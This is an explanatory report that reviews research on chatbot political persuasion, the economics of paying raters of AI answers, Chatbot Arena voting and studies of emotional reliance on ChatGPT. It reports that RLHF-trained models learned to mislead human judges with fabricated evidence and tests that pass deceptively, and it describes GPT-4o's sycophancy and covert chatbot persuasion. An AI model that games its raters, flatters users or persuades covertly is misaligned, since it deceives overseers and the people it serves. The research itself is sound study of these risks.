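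### Chatbots against campaign adverts

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with real political videos, which campaigns already use to persuade people. They drew on the political scientist John Zaller's argument that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. They measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 Prolific participants, and used a separate exercise with real advertisements to measure how hard it was to get people to receive the message.

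In the December 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a teacher called Nicole, which made no significant difference. Another group watched a three-minute video in which a real teacher argued for the policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

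The chatbot raised support by about 12 percentage points and the teacher's video by about 11, averaged across three related questions. Five weeks later, both effects had fallen to about 5 points. Roughly 43% of the initial effect remained, close to the share Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month.

Three minutes is long for a political advert, so the researchers used videos of 30 to 60 seconds in their next experiment, which ran in March 2025. They also switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added two issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public toilets. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the videos increased the share of people who agreed by almost the same amount. The videos did slightly better on a finer five-point scale of agreement.

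Newer chatbots have since proved more persuasive than adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two trials with 19,145 people on Prolific. In August 2025, four chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20 points, while a short video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result from their 2025 study for differences between the samples.

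The November 2025 trial had no videos. Compared with a control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed opinions by 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. Developers have released more capable models since then, so these figures may be too low for the best current systems.

Chatbots may have pulled ahead partly because they wrote more, as well as because the models improved. The August chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation, about twice as many as in the March trial. Reading that much takes two or three minutes, while watching the video takes less than one. Paid participants spend the extra time because it is part of the job, but a campaign would have to persuade people to spend it. A fairer test might compare a chatbot with several adverts that take the same total time.

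### The cost of finding a listener

Chen and colleagues then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. In February 2025, they spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's social networks inviting people to a conversation. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and attracted 650 clicks, but only 55 people (about 0.4% of the accounts reached) typed anything to the chatbot. In the survey experiments, at least 97% of participants assigned to a chatbot stayed to answer the final questions.

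In March, the researchers offered people on Meta $1 to have a conversation. About 1.2% of the 8,253 people who saw this advert typed something to the chatbot, roughly three times the earlier rate. The adverts ran at different times and were not randomly assigned, so the payment may not explain the whole increase. The payment also attracted people who did not want to talk, and in 59% of the conversations that opened, the person typed nothing.

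To estimate the cost of persuading a voter, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect they expected it to have, which they took to be 5 percentage points. For the unpaid advert, each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents to run the model, so the cost per persuaded voter was

$3.68 / 0.05 = about $74.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
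|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advert on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changes their stated position on a policy, which may not change how they vote.

The chatbots look cheaper, but the estimate scales down only the video's effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. They acknowledge that this may favour the chatbot, because people on Prolific engaged with it more than people on Meta did.

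With the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept 14% of its effect, the unpaid Meta advert would cost about $526 per persuaded voter. The discount for a chatbot is probably smaller than for a video, since someone who types a reply must be giving the conversation some attention. But nobody in this exercise measured that discount, so the estimates do not establish which method is cheaper.

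The number of available listeners also limits a campaign. Chen and colleagues estimated that talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would gain 5,500 supporters. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters, even with the 99% discount. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults on Meta might gain 57,000, if people kept responding at the same rate.

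### From paid listeners to a population

A trial's result is the first term in a longer calculation:

population effect = effect among listeners × share who start × share who stay × share of the effect that lasts.

For illustration, suppose a chatbot changes support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people who finish a conversation. If 5% of the public would start one, half of those would stay, and 40% of the effect lasts, the change in the whole population is

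10 points × 5% × 50% × 40% = 0.1 point.

That is one extra supporter per 1,000 people. It could matter in a very close election, but it is a hundredth of the trial result.

The share of people who start is the least certain term and can vary widely. The table below varies that share while keeping the effect at 10 points and the portion that lasts at 40%. The share in the top row comes from the unpaid Meta adverts, and the others are invented.

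| Situation | Share who start | Share who stay | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert for an unfamiliar chatbot | 0.4% | 50% | 0.008 points |
| The example above | 5% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| An assistant that people already use | 50% | 90% | 1.8 points |

Researchers need to define these terms carefully to avoid counting the same loss twice. The 9.4-point average that Hackenburg and colleagues found already includes people who stopped after two turns, so multiplying it by the share who stay would underestimate the effect. People who leave early may also be partly persuaded. It is simplest to count everyone who starts a conversation as a listener, measure the average effect on all of them, and drop the term for staying.

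Researchers should also estimate the effect on people who would start a conversation with the chatbot without being paid. The chatbot will have less room to persuade these people than it had with paid participants if most of them already agree with the campaign that invited them, but it may have more if they are undecided and looking for advice.

Forced exposure can even change which chatbot looks most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to use facts and evidence raised their average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But unpaid people may tire of a long list of facts and leave. If 50% stayed for the ordinary version and only 35% for the factual one, and those who left were unaffected, the ordinary version would have the larger average effect among everyone who started (4.2 points against 3.7).

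When people aren't paid to listen, short messages have an advantage because people can read one in a social media feed without agreeing to a conversation. Suppose a message moves its readers by 7 points and a conversation moves participants by 10. If 10% of people would read the message and 2% would have the conversation, the message would have more than three times the total effect. The advantage of conversation is also uncertain. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

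### Why one conversation may understate AI's influence

The calculation so far assumes that a campaign has to attract people to a chatbot they have never used. But many people already consult an AI assistant every day about work, health or shopping. They start the conversation themselves and want an answer, so an assistant that favours one side of a political question can reach them without anyone paying for their attention.

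Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form relationships with them. A paid trial with one short conversation leaves out this trust, as well as influence that doesn't look like an argument, such as an assistant that summarises the news every morning and regularly omits one party's successes. The election experiments came somewhat closer because participants believed the AI was neutral, but they used it only once.

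Repeated conversations can also stop an effect from fading. Suppose each monthly conversation about an issue adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next month. The effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off at about 16.7. Someone who had only one conversation would be down to 4 points after a month and 1.6 after two. Real opinions may not add up this neatly, and people who have already been persuaded have less room to move further.

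There is some evidence that repetition can weaken a chatbot's influence. In the quiz experiment, Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than humans on the first question, but its persuasiveness then fell by about a point per question. Listeners who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became more sceptical, following its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%.

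However, Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave listeners many chances to catch it. When it argued for the right answer, listeners' willingness to follow it did not fall significantly. An assistant that is right about almost everything might keep its users' trust and mislead them on the few subjects where they cannot check. A ten-question quiz is too short to show whether this would happen.

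This kind of influence also requires somebody to slant the assistant's answers. In the trials, researchers told the models to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that malicious actors could gain control of AI systems that people rely on for political information. A risk assessment would have to multiply the possible effect by the chance of this happening, and no persuasion trial measures that chance.

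The gap between a trial and real life may be smaller for commercial persuasion. Someone who asks an assistant to recommend a washing machine has already decided to listen and probably intends to buy. Paying people to shop still makes them somewhat less cautious, especially if the researcher provides the money they spend. But such a trial can reproduce real exposure more closely than one that pays people to discuss immigration, and researchers can record what participants buy as well as what they say.

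### Letting participants choose

Researchers can reduce forced exposure by giving some participants a choice. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues (2019) developed such a design in *Persuading the Enemy*, a study of partisan news. They asked participants what they would prefer to watch, then let a random group choose and assigned programmes to the others. They found that partisan media could polarise both its usual audience and people who would not have chosen it.

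A trial of a political chatbot could use the same approach:

1. Ask all participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about politics or about films.
2. Randomly place each person in a choice group or an assigned group.
3. Let people in the choice group have the conversation they want, and randomly give everyone else one of the two.
4. In the assigned group, compare the political and film conversations separately for people who wanted to discuss politics and people who did not.

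The fourth step shows whether the chatbot persuades people who would seek it out, people who would avoid it, or both. The choice group shows how many people actually choose politics, which may differ from how many said they would.

The choice group also provides another way to estimate the effect on people who choose politics:

effect on choosers = (average in choice group − average after assigned film chat) / share choosing politics.

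This works because people in the choice group who pick films have the same experience as those assigned to films. Any difference between the choice group's average and the assigned film group's average must come from the people who picked politics, as long as being offered a choice doesn't itself affect opinions.

Suppose average support for a policy is 50 out of 100 after an assigned film chat, 60 after an assigned political chat and 50.8 in the choice group, where 20% of people pick politics. Assigning the political chat raises support by 10 points on average. But it raises support by only 4 points (0.8 / 0.2) among people who would choose that chat, perhaps because they already have firm opinions. For the average to be 10, the effect on everyone else must be 11.5 points. A researcher who multiplied the average effect of the assigned chat by the share who choose politics would predict a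 change of 2 points in the choice group, when the real change is 0.8.

The method requires a large sample when few people choose politics. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the uncertainty by five, so a 1-point margin of error in the difference between the groups becomes 5 points in the effect on choosers. With the 0.4% starting rate from the Meta adverts, the margin would be 250 points, making the estimate useless. Researchers could instead recruit people who have already opened a political chatbot and, with their consent, randomly vary what it tells them.

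Choosing between two paid conversations is easier than choosing between a chatbot and an evening with friends. Researchers can make the choice more realistic by paying for the opening and closing questions and letting people skip the conversation, or leave it at any point, without losing money. They should tell participants this clearly at the start. They should also include everyone in the analysis, even those who never talked to the chatbot, and report how many people left after each message.

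Some participants would still stay out of politeness or because they know researchers are watching. A covert experiment on the discussion site Reddit avoided this by trying to persuade people who did not know they were in a study and so could not consent to it.

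## Paying people to rate AI answers

Ratings of AI answers measure how often a model gives false or harmful answers, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they also change the model. People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of ratings and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the main model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. If the way raters are paid makes them hurry, the reward model learns what hurried people approve of, and the main model learns to produce it.

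Mistakes that many raters share do more harm than random carelessness, because collecting more ratings doesn't average them out. Ratings copied from a chatbot have the same problem. If hurried raters tend to prefer confident answers, ten times as many ratings will just train the model more reliably to sound confident.

### What it costs to check an answer

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid workers on Prolific 60p to look for errors in a pair of chatbot answers and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair, which leaves little time to look anything up.

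Suppose a rater on these terms needs two and a half minutes to read and judge a pair, and another five to check the facts.

| Approach | Minutes per pair | Pairs per hour | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and judge | 2.5 | 24 | £14.40 |
| Read, check the facts and judge | 7.5 | 8 | £4.80 |

The careful rater loses two-thirds of her income, and if nobody knows the right answers, the researcher can't tell that her work is better.

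When raters miss errors, a model looks safer than it is, and it may rank above a model that makes fewer errors. Suppose model A makes a factual error in 10% of its answers and model B in 20%, but A's errors are clumsily written and B's are well written. Raters who check facts might catch 90% of both models' errors, flagging 9% of A's answers and 18% of B's. Hurried raters might catch 80% of A's errors but only 20% of B's, flagging 8% of A's answers and 4% of B's. Model B would then look safer than model A, even though it makes errors twice as often.

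Approval systems can make this worse. Hosking and colleagues accepted only workers with a 100% approval rating, so a single rejected task could have shut someone out. This gives workers good reason to avoid unusual answers. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle error. If one of them reports it, at least three of the other four will miss it 82% of the time. A researcher who judges raters by their agreement with the majority will then consider her unreliable. A majority vote will also usually miss the error, because three or more of the five raters will notice it only 6% of the time.

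If researchers approve work based on whether it follows written guidelines, raters learn to look for whatever the guidelines mention. For example, if the guidelines say that a safe answer includes a warning, a busy rater may rate dangerous instructions as safe because they begin with one.

### Confident answers hide mistakes

Hosking and colleagues tested how well paid raters notice errors, though they did not vary pay. In their first experiment, one group of workers scored answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked whether the same answers contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a model could score well while often being wrong.

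To test whether workers were clicking at random, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different question. Workers rated it below the relevant answer more than 97% of the time. This shows that they read the answers, but not that they looked up the facts.

In the second experiment, the researchers told several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Workers judged 1,500 answers in five styles, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them.

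| Style of answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers thought the confident answers had the fewest errors, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they were testing. But the workers underestimated errors in every style, most of all in the confident answers.

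More assertive answers also tended to get higher scores for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone may have raised the scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident. If the tone did raise scores, RLHF would encourage models to sound confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

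### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested more directly whether training on imperfect ratings makes a model's errors harder to spot. They took two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs, and compared each before and after RLHF. Both tasks had known correct answers. The researchers used three training signals:

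- a reward model that imitated careful human judgements of similar answers
- a reward model based on unpaid votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots
- for the programs, whether they passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the models' work, without telling them which version produced it. The readers had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict or $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program and earned $1 to $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they said they were.

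| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training raised the judges' approval but hardly improved the models' work. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests the judges wrote.

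The judges had a financial reason to be right, and they tried at least as hard with the trained models. The readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In the first row of the table, readers were wrong so often that they earned about $2.12 a question, less than the $2.25 they would have earned by tossing a coin. A bonus can't help people who lack the time or knowledge to spot a mistake, just as it did little for the weakest students in the mathematics tests described earlier.

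When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead of imitated ratings, the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers. This suggests that flaws in the ratings, rather than RLHF in general, caused much of the problem. The experiment used few judges and models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. It also didn't compare judges who were paid different amounts. It does show how a model can learn to exploit what raters miss, whether because of low pay or for some other reason.

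### Paying for accuracy

If researchers know the answers to some questions, they can mix these in with the rest and pay a bonus for getting them right. The bonus has to make up for the time spent checking:

smallest worthwhile bonus = value of the extra time / (share of questions tested × gain in accuracy).

Five extra minutes spent checking are worth £1.20 to the rater earning £14.40 an hour. Suppose checking raises her chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 90%. If the researcher knows every answer, the bonus must be at least £4 for each correct verdict to make checking worth her time. If the researcher knows only one answer in ten and the rater can't tell which, the bonus must be at least £40 for each tested pair she gets right. The average cost is then £3.60 a pair, six times the original fee. Paying £14.40 an hour for careful work would cost only £1.80 a pair, but an hourly rater has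 no financial reason to spend the time checking unless she could lose the job over poor results.

The hidden questions have to look like the others. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The tests looked like ordinary questions for half of the participants, and included an instruction saying which answer to select for the rest.

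With disguised tests, people who passed got 92.2% of the other questions right and people who failed got 81.1%. With obvious tests, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised tests therefore seem better at identifying careful raters, though the groups were small. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether offering it made anyone more accurate.

Raters can game these tests by spotting repeated questions and sharing the answers. They can also work just hard enough to pass. Adding more test questions makes luck less important, but lets raters aim closer to the pass mark without much risk. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' mathematical model, quadrupling the number of questions therefore reduces the variance in who passes by only a little more than half, whereas the variance would fall exponentially if raters' effort stayed the same.

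The choice of questions matters too. Liu, Cai and colleagues picked theirs by finding pairs on which an existing reward model was almost certain. Such questions have clear answers, but a rater could probably get them right by asking a chatbot, and they don't show whether she can find the subtle errors that matter most for safety. Researchers could instead plant factual errors in confident, well-written answers. They could then use the results to correct the model's measured error rate:

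true error rate = (share flagged − false alarms) / (share of planted errors caught − false alarms).

If raters flag 4% of a model's answers, catch 31% of planted errors and wrongly flag 1% of sound answers, the estimated error rate is (4 − 1) / (31 − 1), or 10%. This correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the model's own.

Bonuses that depend on confidence can also backfire. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a judge who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who said she was unsure earned $2. Someone with no idea could therefore expect $5 by picking a side and claiming certainty. The researchers had deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. A payment that rewards honesty is

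payment = maximum × (1 − (p − x)²),

where p is the probability the rater gives that an answer is correct, and x is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. With a maximum of $9, someone with no idea earns $6.75 by saying 50% and an average of $4.50 by claiming certainty. Researchers still need to know the correct answer to calculate the payment.

### Scoring raters against each other

Many ratings have no correct answer, such as which of two polite refusals is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing raters with experts works poorly for preferences because people legitimately differ. It proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. But a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one would pass this check.

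Another approach, called peer prediction, pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. In theory, researchers can set the payments so that each rater earns the most by answering honestly, as long as everyone else does too. But raters may also earn well by all giving the same answer, whatever they think.

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested this with more than 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Players pretended to be children who had each secretly received one of two kinds of sweet from the same house, and reported which kind they had. The house was one of two types, which gave out the sweets in different proportions, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. Under one payment rule, players would average $0.91 if everyone was honest, but $1.20 or $1.50 if they all named the same sweet every time.

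Under rules like this, most players learned to coordinate on an uninformative answer. Changing the payments discouraged this coordination but did not make players honest. In games without peer prediction, most players were honest anyway.

The game may exaggerate the problem. Players had 20 or 30 rounds to learn from each other's reports, whereas raters on a large project may never see anyone else's answers. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that honest reporting took little effort in the game and that nobody had told players about the benefits of everyone being honest. The method might do more good where people would otherwise guess carelessly.

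Raters who copy from the same chatbot will tend to agree without needing to coordinate. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that discounts this kind of agreement:

1. Ask a chatbot to answer the same questions as the raters.
2. Group together the questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer.
3. Give a rater a point when she agrees with another rater on a question.
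4. Take away a point if her answer also matches the other rater's answer to a different question in the same group.
5. Average the results over many questions.

Suppose the chatbot prefers answer A in every pair in a group. Two raters who copy it will always agree, so they gain a point for agreeing on the same question and lose a point for agreeing across different questions. Their score is zero, which is also the average score for raters who always choose A or who guess. Two careful raters might agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions, for an average score of 0.3.

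To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the raters in real data sets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. They measured how often each scoring method ranked a real rater above a cheat. In a data set of preferences between chatbot answers, the new method did so 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four alternatives. With the least favourable mixtures of cheats, some alternatives did worse than chance.

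The method works best when the researcher uses the same chatbot as the cheats, and it protects only against simple cheating. A rater who combines her own opinion with a chatbot's answer could still get an undeserved score. The test also treated all the original raters as honest, although some may have been careless.

Peer scoring rewards shared mistakes, which is a basic weakness in a safety measure. If most raters trust confident answers, they will agree more often than chance would predict, and a rater who looks up the facts will lose points. Researchers can use peer scores to find people who aren't doing the work, but they need planted errors or expert checks to find errors that everyone missed.

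### Thumbs up for flattery

Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer aren't paid, so they have no reason to rush through a quota or please a researcher. But they may click because the answer made them feel good. Such ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made it so agreeable that it reinforced users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

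OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses what may have made a model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering or agreeable. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful when tested alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much the ratings contributed.

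The tests before release also relied partly on unpaid users. OpenAI gave the new version to a few people, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good too. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

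In this case, paid staff noticed a problem that didn't show up in unpaid users' ratings. The staff were also experienced specialists who spent a long time with the model, so the two groups differed in more than pay. But the case shows that a rating doesn't measure safety just because the rater is unpaid. A user who asks whether to stop taking her medication may give a high rating to the answer she hoped for, before she can know whether it was good advice.

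### Votes in public arenas

Chatbot Arena had collected about 2 million votes from unpaid visitors by October 2024. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals which models they were and uses the votes to rank the models. Voters choose their own questions and may care about the answers, but they can vote without reading them.

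*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated careless voting in a public sample of 55,000 votes on 64 models. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved one of the three models examined from 39th place to 34th and another from 36th to 41st, while the third stayed 21st. Random votes mostly pull models' scores closer together, so large changes in rank are likely only when models are nearly tied or have few votes. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the sample. The simulation shows how sensitive the rankings are to careless votes, but it can't show how wrong they are because nobody knows what share of real voters are careless.

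Careless voters are also hard to identify. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions. The students still agreed very little, so someone who disagrees with other voters may just have different tastes. The researchers suggest comparing a voter's overall ranking of the models with other people's, or asking voters to explain their choices. But explanations take time, and unpaid visitors can easily leave.

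*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change the order near the top of a ranking. Removing the same number at random would usually make no difference, but first place still doesn't prove that a model is better than the one in second.

Unpaid voting also attracts people with other motives, since a high ranking brings a company publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites research which found that a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top places. It also reports that Chatbot Arena tries to detect bots and malicious users and limits the votes from each internet address. These measures are better suited to stopping organised cheating than to getting honest visitors to check facts.

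Unpaid ratings avoid the distortions caused by per-item fees and the fear of rejection, but they favour answers that please people immediately, and they come only from people who choose to rate. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead judges even when the training signal came from unpaid arena votes. Developers can use unpaid ratings to learn what people like, but to measure false or harmful answers, they should pay qualified people by the hour, give them enough time to check, and test them with planted errors. If users prefer a new model but these checkers find more errors in it, the developer should find out why before training it further on user ratings.

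## Checking results against unpaid users and natural experiments

Researchers can check a paid study against the behaviour of unpaid users, but a simple comparison can be misleading. Unpaid users choose how often they use AI and what they use it for, so any difference could come from the kind of people they are. To avoid this problem, researchers can control who gets the AI or look for a natural experiment, an event such as a ban or an outage that leaves some people with access and others without it, almost at random.

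### A paid trial beside real use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT by both analyzing real use and running a trial with paid participants (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

To analyze real use, the researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence, without anyone reading the conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months and received 4,076 replies to a voluntary survey.

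The trial recruited 2,539 people and offered them $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a warm voice or a reserved voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or whatever they liked.

In both parts of the study, a small group of people had most of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was correlated with emotional dependence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in both parts chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 20% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users. A third of the heavy users will then be lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else, even if ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness. Trial participants who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more.

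The methods gave different results for voice. On the real platform, most of the emotional signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the paid trial, which assigned voice at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that it led to more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional contact tend to choose voice. The paid trial thus corrected the misleading impression from unpaid users that voice itself made conversations more emotional.

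The trial may have missed some of the effect of voice, though. Most participants did little more than the required minimum, and nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Phang and colleagues expected the assigned topics and voices to reduce emotional use. Voice might still strengthen attachment among people who choose to use it.

A paired study works only if both halves measure the same thing, and here the researchers applied the same set of classifiers to both. Neither half included a group that used no chatbot, so although trial participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, they might have become less lonely without using one.

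### Paying existing users to stop

Another way to study people who already use AI is to pay them to give it up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. It randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Asking the comparison group to stop for a day was meant to reduce demand effects and keep dropout similar in the two groups.

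Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for two weeks, and that group also saw other people in person more often. The effect is small, and expectations could explain part of it because participants knew what they had given up.

The design covers habits that people formed on their own, which a trial that introduces people to AI cannot do. But it includes only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Respondents to METR's survey said they would accept a median pay cut of 29% to keep AI tools, which is $290 a week for someone earning $1,000 a week, so the $40 offer probably leaves out many of the people who rely on AI most.

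### The same issue in ordinary use and in a set conversation

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) offers the closest comparison of forced exposure with ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot with ChatGPT-like features and recruited registered voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, as in a typical persuasion trial.

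Velez and colleagues also ran two side tests. In one, they paid the voters to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. In the other, 1,000 people on Prolific talked to a chatbot about basic income or an unrelated subject.

| Setting | Who chose the subject | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of ordinary use, hidden persuasion | Participants | 0.034 |
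| Set discussion of social media, hidden persuasion | Researchers | 0.17 |
| One set conversation, open persuasion | Researchers | 0.36 |
| One set conversation on Prolific, open persuasion | Researchers | 0.56 or 0.82, depending on the model |

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion therefore had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. If the question had been a ballot proposal, the open conversation would have changed 21% of votes and the hidden persuasion about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

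The Prolific participants shifted more than the voters, which could be because crowdworkers are easier to persuade or more eager to please. But the two tests took place at different times with different people, so pay and platform are possible but unproven explanations.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make the subject more likely to come up.

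Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on these people, the researchers divided the group's overall effect, 0.034, by 0.51. The result, about 0.07, is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and some were weeks old by the final survey. The open conversation came between two identical sets of questions, and participants could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so some of its effect may have been a demand effect.

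The experiment also partly tests whether a familiar assistant gains influence over time. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, and it was not significantly larger among people who trusted the chatbot. But twelve weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant, and the instructions were deliberately restrained.

Unlike organic users, these participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion, and they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They were paid to use the chatbot but not to attend to basic income, so the experiment can separate chatbot use from attention to the topic. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Democrats made up 52% of the people randomised but 39% of registered voters in the three states.

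Velez and colleagues cite comparisons from 1959, 2010 and 2013 in which persuasion experiments found larger effects than appeared in real life. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) reviewed social-science experiments that researchers had run in both the lab and the field. Their results were more encouraging, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of effects, though they warned that selective publication might have distorted it. A rank correlation compares the order of effects and ignores their size, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every field effect were a tenth of the laboratory effect. A paid trial may therefore be a better guide to which of two chatbots is more persuasive than to how many people either would persuade.

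### The Reddit experiment

A team at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could persuade people in a real discussion, so they experimented on people without paying or telling them. *Can AI Change Your View?*, a summary written before the team disclosed the experiment, says that earlier studies often relied on crowdworkers who "receive financial compensation and are aware of being observed".

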